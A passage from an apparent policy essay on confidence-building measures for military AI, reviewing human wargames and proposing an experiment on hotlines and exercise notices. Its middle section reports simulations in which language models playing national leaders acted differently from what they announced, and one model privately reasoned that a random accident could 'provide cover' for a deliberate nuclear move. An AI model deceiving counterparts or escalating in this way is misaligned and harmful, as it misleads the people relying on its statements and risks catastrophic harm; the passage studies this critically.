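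In the first round, before any fighting, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The average severity of these responses did not differ significantly between the groups. But the informed players chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed players. The uninformed players more often chose mid-level moves that would probe the rival (23 times, compared with 14).

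The two groups differed most clearly in the third round, after the rival had attacked both the players' state and its ally with conventional weapons. Informed players proposed limited strikes on the rival's forces. Uninformed players wanted a heavier conventional attack because they thought a show of strength would end the fighting sooner. CSIS reports that this difference was statistically significant, but the two groups gave similar estimates of nuclear risk.

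This result is mildly encouraging for data exchange. However, CSIS made at least six comparisons, and only this one was statistically significant. If the groups did not differ, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

The informed players also seem to have learned that the rival's AI was roughly equal to their own, which is fairly reassuring. They might have reacted very differently if they had learned that the rival was far ahead. And because the estimate came from their own side's intelligence, they never had to decide whether to believe a rival, a decision on which a real data exchange would depend.

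Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the area. Some players feared that the rival's automated warning systems would mistake this for preparations to attack, and they thought direct communication could reduce the risk. That is a good argument for notification. But the exercises varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, so they can't show whether direct communication would have helped.

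### Language models as national leaders

Experienced officials are hard to recruit, so some researchers have used language models as players instead. Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of rival states. In each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. This let Payne count how often the two matched.

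GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly what they had announced in almost three quarters of their turns, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in half. Relying on announcements was most dangerous when a model's honesty varied with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level moves. A rival that relied on its early record would have been misled when the crisis became serious.

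Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with threats, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one. The program disclosed the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced, not to the opponent. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Twice, they turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war.

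The models could explain an accident in a public statement, but sometimes they had a reason not to. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned privately that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Other models treated an accident as a chance to look dangerously unpredictable.

In the Bayesian example, an excuse was informative because innocent states almost always gave one, while only 60% of attackers did. If some innocent states preferred to look dangerous, and only 60% of innocent states gave an excuse, B would learn nothing from either an excuse or silence.

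Payne's games don't show whether explanations work, because accidents were random but the models chose whether to explain. A model that explained might have differed in other ways from one that stayed silent. The instructions also pushed the models towards escalation. In one scenario the models read that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and in others that they would lose their allies if they backed down. This may help explain why no model ever offered a concession.

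There are broader reasons not to treat these models as stand-ins for people. Payne notes that Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a US-China scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models showed no predictable pattern in when they escalated. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) add that models behave differently in simulations than in live operations.

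Such simulations are probably most useful for finding ways a measure could fail. A researcher can run a thousand crises overnight and look for those where a false excuse worked. The results don't show how often a human government would try the same trick.

### From a game to a crisis

Games with human players are useful for comparing first reactions. If two groups get the same scenario with one detail changed, any difference in how they respond probably comes from that detail, provided there are enough players. Recordings of their discussions also show the players' reasons, which in real crises often stay hidden for decades. For example, Lin-Greenberg saw that the drone teams rejected strikes because they feared starting a war over a machine.

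Danger is much harder to reproduce. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than they would in reality, because little is at stake and events move quickly. A real captain with four minutes to decide might be more cautious than a player, or so frightened that an explanation makes no difference.

A team that meets its rival for an afternoon also can't develop the familiarity that American and Soviet officers gained from their annual reviews, so a game may underestimate measures that depend on trust. It could also overestimate a new hotline, because players will generally answer the organisers' calls, whereas Chinese officials left calls unanswered in 2001 and 2023.

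### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have randomly assigned players to games with or without a confidence-building measure for military AI. The frigate incident would be a suitable scenario for such a test.

One team would play A and another would play B. In half the games A's vessel would turn because of a fault, and in the other half because A had secretly decided to attack. The organisers would give half the B teams an exercise notice beforehand, describing how the vessel should behave if it lost its radio link. Separately, they would let half the A teams call B after the turn and say whatever they liked, including lies. B would then estimate the chance that the turn was deliberate and choose whether to wait, move away, disable the vessel or attack A's other ships.

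The experiment needs to include real attacks as well as accidents. Suppose a hotline call reduces the share of B teams that open fire after an accident from 50% to 30%. The hotline would be a success if B still fired in 70% of real attacks, the same rate as without a call. If that rate also fell, to 40%, the hotline would mainly be making B easier to fool. A study that included only accidents could not distinguish between these two outcomes.

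The experiment would need far more games than the seven Lin-Greenberg ran. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 93 accident games with a call and 93 without. Adding the same number of attack games would bring the total to 372.

A written version would be more practical. Researchers could run a few full games, collect the honest and dishonest messages that the A teams sent, and show them to 372 officers, a little over twice the number Lin-Greenberg surveyed. Each officer would decide alone, so the study would miss the debate that a staff would have, but it could also compare a bare excuse with one that B can check, such as a promise to recall the five other vessels. The full games could then continue with the same teams for several months to see whether A started to abuse the hotline once B had learned to trust it.

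The players' nationality also matters, because a measure for Washington and Beijing has to work on Chinese officers as well as American ones. Lin-Greenberg and CSIS both want future games to include more people from outside the United States. The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua would be a sensible place to try the first few games.
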